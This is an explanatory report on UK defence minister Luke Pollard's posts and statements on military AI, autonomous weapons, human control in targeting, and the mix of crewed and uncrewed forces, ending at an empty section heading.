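# Luke Pollard on AI, drones and autonomy in UK defence

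## Luke Pollard's posts and the policy they speak for

Luke Pollard is a British Labour and Co-operative politician who has been a minister in the UK Ministry of Defence since July 2024, first as minister for the armed forces. Since September 2025 he has been Minister of State for Defence Readiness and Industry, responsible for buying military equipment and dealing with its manufacturers. In both jobs he has spoken for the government on drones, on AI in weapons and targeting, and on how far uncrewed machines should replace crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. Much of the policy began with other people. Officials wrote the basic statement on military AI in 2022, under a Conservative government, and outside reviewers drew up the wider strategy in 2025. Pollard has also served under three Defence Secretaries in 2026.

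Pollard comes from Plymouth, home of the Devonport naval base, where his father served as a submariner. He worked in business and public affairs before winning Plymouth Sutton and Devonport in 2017. His early defence campaigns were about crewed ships. He used his first Commons speech to call for more frigates, and he fought to keep HMS Albion and HMS Bulwark, two amphibious assault ships based in his constituency. He served as shadow environment secretary before becoming Labour's shadow armed forces minister in February 2022, the month of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nothing similar on drones or AI stands out from his years in opposition, so there is little earlier material to compare with his statements in office.

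### What each post controls

The armed forces post is mainly about operations. The Ministry of Defence's *Minister of State (Minister for Armed Forces)* page, which dates from Pollard's Conservative predecessors, lists operational policy, the generation of forces, NATO planning, overseas bases and the three services. Pollard's remit from July 2024 was probably similar, though he held the post at the lowest ministerial rank. His colleague Maria Eagle was responsible for equipment. Her brief, as listed on the ministry's *Minister of State (Minister for Defence Procurement and Industry)* page, included procurement, the equipment plan, research and Defence Digital, the department's technology arm. When Pollard talked about drones in that first year, he was therefore speaking as the minister for the forces that would use them, while Eagle handled the contracts.

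In September 2025 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, gave Pollard an enlarged version of Eagle's job. Days later, in *Minister Pollard speech at DSEI*, delivered at the London arms fair, Pollard said his new title included the word "readiness" because the job was about being able to use equipment as well as "buying stuff". The Ministry of Defence's *Luke Pollard MP* page describes him as deputy Defence Secretary. His current brief covers procurement and its reform, exports, military aid to Ukraine, the AUKUS pact with Australia and the United States, the fighter jet that the UK is developing with Italy and Japan, and "AI capability and industry".

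Pollard shares responsibility for AI with two other ministers. Louise Sandher-Jones, armed forces minister since June 2026, leads on "AI innovation for the force" as well as operations and intelligence, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Louise Sandher-Jones MP* page. Calvin Bailey is responsible for "AI innovation for organisational skills", according to the list headed *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for Veterans and People)*. Pollard probably answers for acquiring AI and Sandher-Jones for what units do with it, but the division is vague. The word "drone" does not appear in any of the three ministers' lists of responsibilities.

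The clearest limit on Pollard's job is money. In the summer of 2026, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked him how far the department's settlement fell short of its original request. Pollard replied that he had not been involved in "those precise discussions", which the previous Defence Secretary had held with the Treasury. He also cannot start a large programme on his own authority. The Ministry of Defence's four-year spending plan, *The Defence Investment Plan* (DIP, 2026), allows new work to begin only once the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, has judged it affordable and deliverable. Taskforce RAID, a unit that ministers launched in June 2026 to get AI to the forces quickly, reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces.

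### From the 2022 AI policy to the 2026 spending plan

The policy on military AI starts with the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a statement from June 2022. It argues for treating AI like electricity, where engineers begin with what a system should achieve and deal with safety during design, manufacture and use. It warns against "early self-imposed limitations" that technology would soon overtake. The statement does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires some form of human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. In 2024 the department turned this approach into internal rules, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. A later Ministry of Defence report on responsible AI calls the first part of those rules the department's main framework for adopting the technology.

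Labour took office in July 2024 with John Healey as Defence Secretary and commissioned the Strategic Defence Review (SDR) from outside reviewers. Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary general, led the work with General Sir Richard Barrons and the foreign policy specialist Fiona Hill. The review came out in June 2025 with 62 recommendations, including a shift towards AI and uncrewed systems and a Digital Targeting Web, a network linking sensors, commanders and weapons. The government accepted all 62 but had not yet worked out, programme by programme, how to pay for them.

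That was the purpose of the DIP. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee (2026), which examines government spending, called it the main mechanism for turning the review into an affordable programme, and noted that it had been due in autumn 2025. It was late because the department and the Treasury could not agree on the cost. Healey resigned on 11 June 2026. Lawless (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Britain sets out a plan for future defense*, that Healey wanted defence spending to reach 3% of GDP by 2030, while the Treasury's plan would have taken it to 2.68%. Al Carns, who had succeeded Pollard as armed forces minister, also left. That evening the Prime Minister's Office named Dan Jarvis, a former Parachute Regiment officer, as Defence Secretary (*Ministerial appointment*, 2026).

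Jarvis presented the plan to Parliament in *Defence Investment Plan*, the oral statement that accompanied its publication on 30 June, after less than three weeks in the job. The department is to spend £298 billion over four years, with £15 billion more spending power than the government had agreed a year earlier. Opposition MPs had been quoting larger needs. The Leader of the Opposition attributed a figure of £28 billion to the Chief of the Defence Staff, and the Liberal Democrat spokesperson attributed a minimum of £18 billion to the national security adviser. Under the plan, spending reaches 2.7% of GDP by the end of the decade, which is almost exactly the Treasury path that Healey had resigned over.

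Jarvis lasted under six weeks at Defence. In July Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister. He appointed Wes Streeting to Defence, made Jarvis security minister and kept Pollard in his post, according to the government's list of *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). He also made Healey Chancellor of the Exchequer, which, as UK Defence Journal editor George Allison pointed out, put the minister who had quit in a row over defence funding in charge of the Treasury. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), a survey published in September by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, reminded readers of Jarvis's time at Defence. Of the defence ministers who took office in July 2024, only Pollard and Lord Coaker, who speaks for the department in the House of Lords, are still there.

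The AI policy has been under revision throughout this period. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), the department's AI ethics advisers discussed an update to the responsible AI policy in December 2025. It was their first meeting since February, and the SDR had come out in between. The department had yet to confirm who would chair the panel in future. In the DIP, the department promised a new strategic approach to AI and clear frameworks for dependable and responsible use. It has said it will build on or replace the 2022 statement.

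### Uncrewed, autonomous and AI-enabled

Ministers use three words for the new equipment, often in the same sentence, and they mean different things.

An *uncrewed* system, commonly called a drone, is an aircraft, vessel or vehicle with no one aboard. Either a person or software may steer it. Soldiers use a ground station to control the Army's Watchkeeper, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft that the department is replacing under the DIP.

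*Autonomous* describes how much a machine does without further human direction. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without another human decision, though states dispute the exact definition. The department's 2022 statement gave the example of a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles, where the system might have to detect them and open fire faster than a human could react. A ship with such a system may well have a full crew.

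*AI-enabled* is the broadest of the three. The department applies it to any platform, process or system that includes AI, which it defines as technologies that let machines do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially by learning from data. NEXUS, a cloud-based command system for air and missile defence, uses AI to support decisions. It is software, so there is nothing to crew, and supporting a commander's decision is different from attacking a target.

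A small attack drone that a soldier flies by video link is uncrewed but not autonomous, and it may contain no AI. A ship's gun that fires by radar and fixed rules can be autonomous without machine learning. Collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the RAF wants to fly alongside its fighters, are meant to be uncrewed, autonomous and AI-enabled. The distinction matters for policy because software aboard a crewed ship or in a headquarters can reduce human control over force, while buying more drones does not by itself do so.

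Official usage is looser than this. In the DIP's foreword, Jarvis promised over £5 billion for "advanced uncrewed systems". The executive summary allots over £5 billion to "autonomous systems", and a later passage calls the same programme the department's largest ever drone investment. The items listed under it include a centre for standards and testing and the use of a training ground in Canada. The headline figure doesn't show how much of the money will buy machines that make decisions. Pollard also mixes the terms. In June 2026 he told MPs that the Navy would have "more autonomous, uncrewed capabilities". "Autonomous" here probably means little more than modern and uncrewed, and it would be a mistake to read a position on weapons law into it.

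### Reading a minister's words as evidence

Pollard's statements come in several forms, which are evidence of different things. A written answer is a formal reply to an MP's question. Officials normally draft it, and the department publishes it under a minister's name. It is good evidence of the government's position on that date, especially when different ministers sign the same sentences, but it shows little about what Pollard himself thinks.

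Oral answers are more personal but less exact. In an urgent question, which forces a minister to come to the Commons at short notice, the opening statement is prepared but the follow-up questions are unpredictable. Hansard's *Strategic Defence Review* (2026), the official record of the debate, reports that Pollard said in April 2026 that the government had "accepted" all 62 of the SDR's recommendations. On 15 June an MP asked how many of them the government was still "committed to", and he answered, "All of them." An MP then complained, in the exchange recorded as Hansard's *Point of Order* (2026), that Pollard had also called the recommendations "supported", and that "committed" has a specific financial meaning in the civil service. The complaint was fair, because a government can accept a recommendation without having set aside money for it, and a quick oral answer doesn't make clear which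 the minister meant.

Pollard has the most freedom in speeches, though they carry departmental slogans too. At the 2025 arms fair he joked that the ministry's press team had rewarded him with cake each time he called defence an "engine for growth" in interviews. He used the phrase again in the Commons in June 2026, and the UK Defence Journal found the same theme in his posts on being reappointed that July. The phrase is also a heading in the DIP. It would be unwise to treat it as a personal conviction. The arms fair speech included a story that the press office probably didn't supply. A defence site in his constituency had spent £1.5 million on generator diesel over two years because nobody could get approval for a £70,000 cable repair. Pollard called this an appalling use of taxpayers' money and asked companies to send him other "stupid rules". His impatience with his own department's procedures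 is more likely to be a personal view.

Pollard is also bound by collective responsibility, the convention that ministers argue in private and defend the agreed position in public, or resign. He stayed in post in November 2024 when Healey announced the retirement of Albion and Bulwark, the ships Pollard had campaigned to keep. The dispute over the DIP was a harder test. The day before Healey resigned, Pollard answered for the delay in the Commons, as Hansard's *Defence Investment Plan* records. Four days after the resignation, in the session recorded in Hansard's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), he called Healey a friend and mentor and told MPs that Healey had asked him to stay. "Would I like to go further? Of course," he said of the spending plans. He added that the argument had been about how fast to raise spending and on which capabilities, and that he made no apology for "pushing hard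 within the Government" to win it.

That is about as much dissent as the convention allows a serving minister. It shows that Pollard wanted more money sooner, but not how much more or which programmes he would have put first. Carns has been free to go further since he resigned. In November 2026 he warned that Britain was falling dangerously behind in making military drones, in PoliticsHome's *The UK Is Lagging Behind 'Everyone' In Drone Production, Warns Al Carns* (2026). His warning carries some weight because he had recently done one of the jobs in question, but he also has a resignation to justify. Pollard could not have said the same thing and kept his post, so his silence on the point doesn't show that he disagrees.

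## Human control over weapons and AI in targeting

Pollard's answers on autonomous weapons rely on the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which comes from the 2022 policy. The phrase does not specify when a person must approve an attack. Its meaning in practice depends on how the armed forces find and attack a target, and on how much of that work they use software to do.

### From detection to assessment

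Targeting starts before any weapon fires, when ministers and commanders decide what the operation is for, what the forces may attack and who can approve a strike. Staff plan some attacks days or weeks ahead, but other targets turn up during the fighting. Speed matters most for these, because they may move.

POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes a hypothetical case in which a ground radar detects a suspected enemy tank. The network alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check, and the drone confirms the tank's position. Software then matches the tank to the best weapon nearby, which could be another tank, an armed drone or artillery.

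AI can be used at every step. To detect the tank, software filters more sensor data than any staff could read. An image-recognition model can then help identify it by comparing the drone's pictures with known vehicles, and an analyst can check the result. Software can also set the tank's priority against other targets. *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a Ministry of Defence guide for companies, describes machine learning that ranks targets by risk and mission objectives and gives commanders recommendations in real time. A commander decides whether to attack, weighing the legal rules and the likely harm to civilians. The strike may use a shell that goes where the crew aimed it, or a missile that searches for the target itself. Staff then assess the damage, perhaps using AI to compare images from before and after the strike, and decide whether to attack again.

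A person can approve each attack, which is what "in the loop" means, or supervise the system and stop it if something looks wrong. In a third arrangement, control by exception, the system proceeds by default and a person reviews only the cases it flags as unusual. This is the weakest of the three, because nobody sees an error that the software fails to flag.

Suppose that software proposes 100 targets an hour and one officer must approve each of them. The officer has 36 seconds per target, without a break. Giving each target two minutes would require four officers. If the single officer reviews only the ten targets that the software flags as doubtful, each gets six minutes, but nobody looks at the other 90. These numbers are invented, but *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, mentions a European general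 who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day, or 125 an hour.

The value of the officer's approval also depends on the work that came before it. In December 2025 Alex Blanchard of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, told the department's AI ethics advisers that a false output does harm only if a person believes and acts on it. Safety therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the software. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), others at the meeting warned that AI used earlier in the process can have an "invisible" influence on the final decision. An officer with 36 seconds may see a tidy summary and be unable to tell that it is based on an out-of-date database entry.

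### What the test rules out

The government explained the test most fully in 2024, in its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. It said that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons, does not intend to develop them and thinks that no state should. But it defined them as weapons operating "without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". This definition is close to circular, because the UK rules out weapons with too little human involvement for their context, and the context determines how much is enough. The contextual factors the government listed include the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the time available.

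Under this test, the forces could not use a weapon if no qualified person had set limits on it or no commander would answer for its actions. The government also accepts that human involvement must amount to "meaningful human control", enough to satisfy its ethical principles and international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict that protects civilians. It wants people to exercise judgement during design, purchase and testing as well as in battle. When the policy came out, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign called it significant that the government recognised any limit at all. In their statement, Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, they also complained of a lack of detail.

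A ministerial answer to the House of Lords from about July 2022, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*, allowed human control to take the form of real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters", so a person does not have to approve each attack. An operator might confine a weapon to one area, one hour and one type of target. Those limits could provide tight control on an empty stretch of sea, but much looser control in a town where civilians come and go, because the operator cannot know who will be there when the weapon attacks. The government has left the degree of control to be judged case by case, and its test sets no minimum time for reviewing a target.

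The UK therefore relies heavily on humanitarian law to regulate autonomous weapons. It told the UN that existing law has no gap on autonomy, and it prefers agreed norms and good practice to a new binding treaty. It wants states to keep the talks within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms treaty whose members decide by consensus, so that any rules bind every country likely to build these weapons. Consensus also allows any of those countries to block a rule. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cited reports that the larger military states had watered down a draft text before the treaty's review meeting in November 2026.

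### Pollard's answers, June 2025 to April 2026

On 30 June 2025 the Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours asked how adequate the regulations on autonomous weapons were. In Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Pollard, then armed forces minister, replied that compliance with humanitarian law was "absolutely essential" as the UK adopted more AI-enabled weapons. He did not assess the regulations. When Campbell-Savours pressed him for specific measures to prevent harm, he referred to legal obligations, society's values and talks at the UN. He did not mention human approval or even the human-involvement test.

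On 17 October 2025, in his new post, Pollard answered an MP's written question about the ethical frameworks for defence AI. He said all development and use must be "legal and responsible" (Ministry of Defence, 2025). He cited JSP 936, the ministry's internal rules, which require project teams to address safety, ethical and legal considerations for every use of AI, in line with the five principles of 2022. He did not say which uses of AI would fail to meet these rules.

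In his answer of 4 February 2026, the most relevant to targeting, Pollard said AI could improve "multiple stages" of the targeting cycle by processing information faster, more accurately and more consistently. He said any system supporting targeting would still need context-appropriate human involvement, and AI would not reduce the need for "robust human judgement". He also said that "human responsibility and accountability" for decisions on force "cannot be delegated to machines" (Ministry of Defence, 2026). Taken literally, this is a promise that a person will answer for every decision, but not necessarily make it, which is compatible with letting a machine select the target within limits that a commander has set.

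Pollard went further on nuclear weapons. When an MP asked about safeguards for AI in the systems behind the UK's submarine-based deterrent, he promised "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any potential application" of AI in strategic systems, in the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), dated 2 March 2026. This commitment applies whatever the context, and the word "political" suggests control by elected leaders, not just a trained operator. He did not rule out AI elsewhere in the nuclear system, such as in maintenance or analysing warnings, and he declined to give details on security grounds.

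The last of the five answers went to an MP who had asked in March whether AI firms under contract could be legally required to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations or mass surveillance. Pollard replied on 23 April 2026, in the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces* (2026), that the department "does not compel companies outside of contracts", but he left open what a contract might require. He added that the department "explicitly rules out" autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement, and that its surveillance is lawful and proportionate. The statement on autonomous capabilities was his firmest wording on autonomy, but how much it rules out depends on what counts as context-appropriate.

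Most of this is departmental language. Before Labour took office, Forces News quoted James Cartlidge, then a Conservative defence minister, using the same formula about weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". When Cartlidge later asked about nuclear weapons from the opposition benches, Pollard gave him the same assurance about political control, almost word for word, Craig Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal. No later statement by Pollard on autonomous weapons or AI in targeting has been found, so his view of the dispute that began in May is unknown.

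### The Digital Targeting Web, Asgard and the AI bodies

The Digital Targeting Web is the largest programme these assurances cover. The government has promised £1 billion for it, with a basic version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. It will connect a set of systems, many of which the services already own. General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the SDR, told MPs in July 2026 that the web would feed data from sources ranging from satellites to mobile phones into a secure cloud that AI would manage, "supervised by clever people". The web would then help to rank targets and allocate them to weapons. Supervising a network is looser control than approving each strike, though Barrons was describing the design, not setting a rule for attacks.

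Noah Sylvia's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by RUSI, judged in November 2026 that the programme had strong foundations but gaps in its implementation, and recommended testing it in exercises of realistic size. The web also depends on the Digital Backbone, a shared set of data services that, as POST noted, is behind schedule.

The Army's Project Asgard is meant to help soldiers find and attack targets at much greater distances. The Army took a prototype to Exercise Hedgehog, a NATO exercise in Estonia, in 2025. Maria Eagle, then the procurement minister, presented the project as "the future of warfare". A reporter at the briefing, whose account appears in Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, described AI-powered fire control software and "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools". A recommendation leaves the decision with a soldier, but a demonstration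 of speed does not show whether the soldier has time to disagree with it.

Two bodies inside the department deal with AI more broadly. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit works on policy, and its head briefed the AI Ethics Advisory Panel on updating the 2022 approach. The Defence AI Centre appears to be more technical. Its head of research and experimentation also led technical strategy for AI at Dstl, the department's science laboratory, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025). The panel could only advise, and Drone Wars UK reported in autumn 2026 that the department had replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group.

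Pollard does not name the Digital Targeting Web, Asgard or the Defence AI Centre in any of his five answers. His answer of 4 February implicitly covers the first two, since he applied it to any system that supports targeting. The MP had asked what assessment the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit had made of AI's role in the targeting cycle. Pollard restated the policy without mentioning the unit, so his answer doesn't show whether it had made an assessment.

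### The dispute over removing human approval

In late May 2026 Charles Clover reported in the Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that some officials wanted human involvement in choosing and attacking targets to be optional. The article quoted Al Carns, then armed forces minister, who said there must be a human in the loop, but that "you must have the ability to take the human out" when required, because adversaries would not care about having one. He pointed out that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. He said his view was consistent with government policy.

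Carns had a good case on the wording of the policy. The UK had never adopted a rule as strict as the one Clover said was under review, that weapons "should always require humans to choose the targets". The UK's own example of a ship's missile defences would break such a rule. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no specific UK commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions. She warned that removing them could put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

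The officials' reported aim goes further than what Carns said. The present test always requires human involvement, but already makes human approval of each attack optional in some contexts. Making involvement optional would contradict what Pollard had told Parliament a month earlier, though the officials may have used "involvement" loosely to mean approval. In February, the government had opened a review of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems, saying that the rules needed updating for "the current era of threat".

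Some of the department's staff want targeting to follow the principle of "automation by default, human by exception". Tollast and colleagues reported that the phrase appeared on slides at an industry day for the Digital Targeting Web in March 2026. The principle is unremarkable for moving data between headquarters, but applying it to the decision to strike would leave most attacks without individual human review. That is hard to reconcile with the "robust human judgement" Pollard had promised in February. Tollast and colleagues also found that practitioners lacked a shared understanding of how their roles would change.

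The *Challenge Book* is more reassuring, though not entirely clear. One of its guiding principles, "Assume automation; prove trust", calls for explainable software and permanent audit records. It also requires humans to stay in the loop, and in its example of a future conflict, human operators validate the AI's outputs and check them against the rules of engagement. But the requirement describes humans as "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means the machine would take the decisions. The Ministry of Defence probably meant that AI should augment human decisions, but companies bidding for the work would need to know which reading is correct.

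### Speed and safeguards

The military case for speed comes from the size of a possible war with Russia. The head of the Army wants a British brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a much larger formation. According to Tollast and colleagues, one such army now includes 170 drone crews, along with dozens of headquarters and air defence systems that may be detectable only when they transmit. A commander might face thousands of possible targets and order hundreds of strikes a day. Ministers and senior officers could not oversee each strike as they did in counter-terrorism operations. The government has argued at the UN that autonomy could also protect civilians by giving commanders better evidence in time for their decisions.

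Some practitioners told the RUSI researchers that legal and ethical checks are an unacceptable risk when the enemy ignores them. This is a weak argument for a government that told the UN there are "no waivers or exemptions" from humanitarian law. There are also military reasons for caution, because the enemy can broadcast false signals to draw fire, and forces with limited ammunition can waste it on targets that are easy to find. Tollast and colleagues concluded that fast, decentralised targeting might wear an opponent down without defeating it. Defence technology firms, including Thales and Leonardo, helped to fund their work, so the researchers had no obvious commercial reason to play down automation.

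Critics point to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that staff had rechecked more than a thousand potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. According to Drone Wars UK's summary of the Bloomberg report, some staff relied too heavily on the AI and expected it to flag outdated information. The Pentagon has not published its findings. If the officials are right, the strike is a serious problem for the British position, because people were involved in approving the targets and still missed the error.

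Drone Wars UK also argued that the number of strikes matters. At 1,000 targets a day, a failure rate of 1% would produce ten incidents of civilian casualties daily. The 1% is an assumption, but the example shows how AI could make each strike more accurate and still increase the total harm. There is little evidence that it does make strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose in Somalia when US forces first brought AI into targeting there, and found no sign that the technology had reduced it, though this does not prove that AI caused the increase. Weapons that choose targets themselves have a shorter record. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) cite a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the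 first documented case of its kind in that war. They want the UK to require testing and to be open about how it uses military AI.

The department says it can have both speed and care. Policy officials told the RUSI researchers that they aimed to increase the speed and capacity of targeting "while maintaining quality". The slides from March 2026 made a stronger claim, that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it." Tollast and colleagues thought this misunderstood what safeguards are for, since each check adds a step. The department's ethics advisers had made a more defensible argument in December, that clear boundaries let people decide faster and with more confidence. That is true of work done in advance, such as listing the hospitals that nobody may attack. It doesn't help people check whether a building has changed use since someone last looked,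 which was the check that mattered at Minab.

Little public data exists on how well such checks work. The RUSI researchers expect authority over most strikes to pass to mid-level and even junior commanders in a large war, and ministers to bear the political consequences of attacks they did not control. Pollard has ruled out passing responsibility to a machine, but it could fall on a junior officer who had a few seconds to check a target that software had found, identified and ranked.

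## Combining crewed and uncrewed forces after Ukraine

Finding thousands of targets does little good if a force lacks enough weapons to strike them, and the UK has few tanks, warships and combat jets. *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (Robertson, Barrons and Hill, 2025) proposed expanding the forces cheaply through a "high-low mix", which would keep a core of expensive crewed equipment and surround it with drones, some reusable and some built to fly once. It called for uncrewed and autonomous systems to join the forces "in high numbers" within five years.

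Under the review, the Navy's carriers would launch drones as well as crewed F-35B jets, and the RAF would fly uncrewed jets alongside its fighters. The Army would use drones with its armoured vehicles and attack helicopters, which the reviewers thought it still needed to take and hold ground. The reviewers did not expect machines to replace soldiers, and saw no scope for cutting the number of full-time personnel.

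### What 20-40-40 means for a brigade

The reviewers thought the Army would probably need a mix of 20% crewed platforms to control 40% reusable systems (such as drones that survive repeated missions), and 40% "consumables" (shells, rockets, missiles and one-way attack drones). They did not explain what the percentages measure.

The 20-40-40 ratio makes more sense as a rough guide to where fighting power should come from than as a count of equipment or a split of the budget. As a count, it would give a brigade with 200 crewed vehicles 400 reusable drones, which is plausible, but also only 400 consumables, including every shell, and the brigade could fire those in a morning. The budget split was different. The head of the Army, General Sir Roly Walker, wanted to spend half the money on the crewed 20% and half on everything else, according to Fiorenza (2025), in *UK Chief of General Staff pitches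 British Army Growth through Transformation*. If 20-40-40 were also a count, the average crewed vehicle would then cost only four times as much as the average drone or shell. In a brigade that drew its fighting power from this mix, crews would stay further back and direct the fight, reusable drones would scout and carry weapons forward, and consumables would do much of the destruction.

Walker gave the example of a pair of attack helicopters, which can destroy 16 targets from 16 km away with the weapons they carry. Buying two more would raise that to 32. For the same money, he said, the Army could instead add reusable and one-way drones to the original pair and destroy more than 200 targets from over 50 km away.

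These kill figures are theoretical, and the comparison depends on how many drones reach their targets. If the enemy stopped nine in ten drones but none of the helicopters' missiles, the drones would add about 18 kills, barely more than the extra helicopters would. The advantage would then be far less than elevenfold, though the drones might still be worth having because their crews would be further from danger.

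The Army has started on this. Under Project NYX, it plans to have up to 24 armed drones flying with its Apache helicopters by 2030, according to the government press release *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* (2026). But Barrons thought the Army had money for roughly "the first 20%" of the mix. In Forces News' *Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative*, he estimated that it needed perhaps another £500 million a year to move faster. Without that money, the Army would mostly have its existing crewed forces.

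### StormShroud and the 2025 speech

Pollard presented the review's plan to air force chiefs on 17 July 2025, standing in for the Defence Secretary (*Minister for the Armed Forces speech at Global Air & Space Chiefs' Conference 2025*). He said "every single unit across every single service", not just niche units, would move to a combination of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems. This went further than the review, which recommended "a shift towards greater use" of autonomy and AI. Pollard gave no date for the change and did not say how much uncrewed equipment each unit would need.

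His main example was StormShroud, a small RAF drone that jams enemy radar. He admitted that autonomous aircraft could sound like science fiction to voters in Plymouth, and said talking about a system that already existed would help build public support.

A radar detects an aircraft by sending out radio pulses and picking up their faint echoes. A jammer transmits signals that hide or confuse those echoes, and it needs less power the closer it is to the radar. At a tenth of the distance, it needs a hundredth of the power. Flying a crewed jet that close would expose the pilot to the missiles that the radar guides, so the StormShroud drone goes instead. It weighs no more than 25 kg and carries a jammer called BriteStorm, whose manufacturer, Leonardo, told FlightGlobal that losing one to protect a crewed aircraft "would be tolerable". If the jamming works, the F-35s and Typhoons behind the drone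 are harder to find and shoot down.

Pollard called the drones "autonomous wingman" aircraft, but they can't keep up with a jet. StormShroud cruises at 46 knots. It would take more than three hours to reach a radar 150 nautical miles away, while a jet flying ten times as fast would take about 20 minutes. Janes, the defence publisher, said the jets would presumably have to launch the drones, but crews on the ground launch StormShroud by catapult. It would therefore have to set off hours ahead and circle near the target. The basic aircraft can stay up for as long as 16 hours, so this is feasible for a planned raid, but StormShroud would be much less help to pilots who had to take off at short notice.

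Pollard also praised StormShroud for going from "factory to front-line in record time". Its development was quick, taking about a year from an urgent request, but "front-line" was premature. The RAF had announced its entry into service in May 2025, but its first flight in service came in June, a month before Pollard spoke, according to the RAF's *StormShroud Takes Flight*. Crews spent the rest of the year working out how to use it, and by 2026 work had only "begun" on its advanced autonomy. In a June 2026 press release, the government then promised to bring StormShroud into service "this year".

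### Storm Fighter and the argument for keeping pilots

A year later, on 16 July 2026, Pollard described a more ambitious aircraft at the same conference. In the *Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP keynote speech*, he announced that the RAF's collaborative combat aircraft would be called Storm Fighter. It would act as a "guardian angel" and an "attack dog" for Typhoons, F-35s and Tempest, the planned British-Italian-Japanese fighter.

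Wes Streeting, who became Defence Secretary a few days later, gave more detail in *Defence Secretary Wes Streeting MP, keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit*. A Typhoon pilot would control five of the uncrewed jets up to 500 miles ahead. They would carry missiles, gather information and confuse the enemy, though neither minister explained who would authorise an attack. Each would cost a fifth as much as a Typhoon, so adding five would double the total cost. In return, the RAF could send them into defences where it would hesitate to risk a pilot.

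Streeting wanted a demonstrator in the air in 2027 and Storm Fighter in operation by the end of the decade. Three weeks earlier, the government had promised only a demonstrator by 2030. The 2027 date is realistic because BAE Systems had already built a test aircraft, Brontanax (Janes, 2026). The date for the operational aircraft is harder to judge, because the government had not yet chosen a design or contractor when Pollard announced the name, according to *UK Unveils Storm Fighter Loyal Wingman Program* (Newdick, 2026).

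In the same speech, Pollard rejected the idea of "replacing crewed aircraft completely". He argued that this was the wrong lesson to take from Ukraine because the UK has no land border with Russia, belongs to NATO, and has global interests that require the air power "only combat jets and deep strike can deliver".

The point about the border is sound for the defence of Britain itself. Many of Ukraine's drones are short-range weapons for a front line that runs through its own territory. One Ukrainian operator described modifying a commercial drone to fly 15 km out and back, which would be little use against a bomber over the North Sea. The argument is weaker for the Army, because British troops are stationed in Estonia, which borders Russia, and in a war they could face much the same drones as the Ukrainians do.

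NATO membership helps Pollard's case because the alliance has large air forces and plans to win control of the air, which neither side has done in Ukraine. Streeting blamed the lack of air control for more than a million casualties on a front line that had barely moved in years. If he is right, Ukraine relies on drones partly because it lacks NATO's air power. But membership could also support the opposite policy, with the UK specialising in drones and leaving more of the crewed flying to its allies. Pollard did not address that option.

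His best evidence was on global commitments. He said the RAF flew over 3,000 hours of defensive missions and intercepted more than 100 drones and missiles during Iran's attacks in the Middle East earlier in 2026. The RAF reported that F-35Bs shot down drones over Jordan and that a Typhoon destroyed one heading for Qatar. Jets could reach these places quickly and patrol large areas, which small drones could not have done. But jets were not the only defence even there, since the RAF Regiment's ground crews also brought down drones.

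"Deep strike" complicates his argument because it includes missiles and long-range drones, which carry no crew. On the day of Pollard's speech, the RAF announced Storm Fire, a one-way attack drone with a range of 1,000 miles. The reviewers had also given a different reason for keeping pilots. They wanted a crewed aircraft at the centre of the RAF's system "until Artificial Intelligence and autonomy reach the necessary levels of capability and trust". That reason could stop applying as the technology improves. Pollard's argument gives crewed jets a more permanent place because it rests on the UK's geography, which won't change.

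### Would it work in Ukraine?

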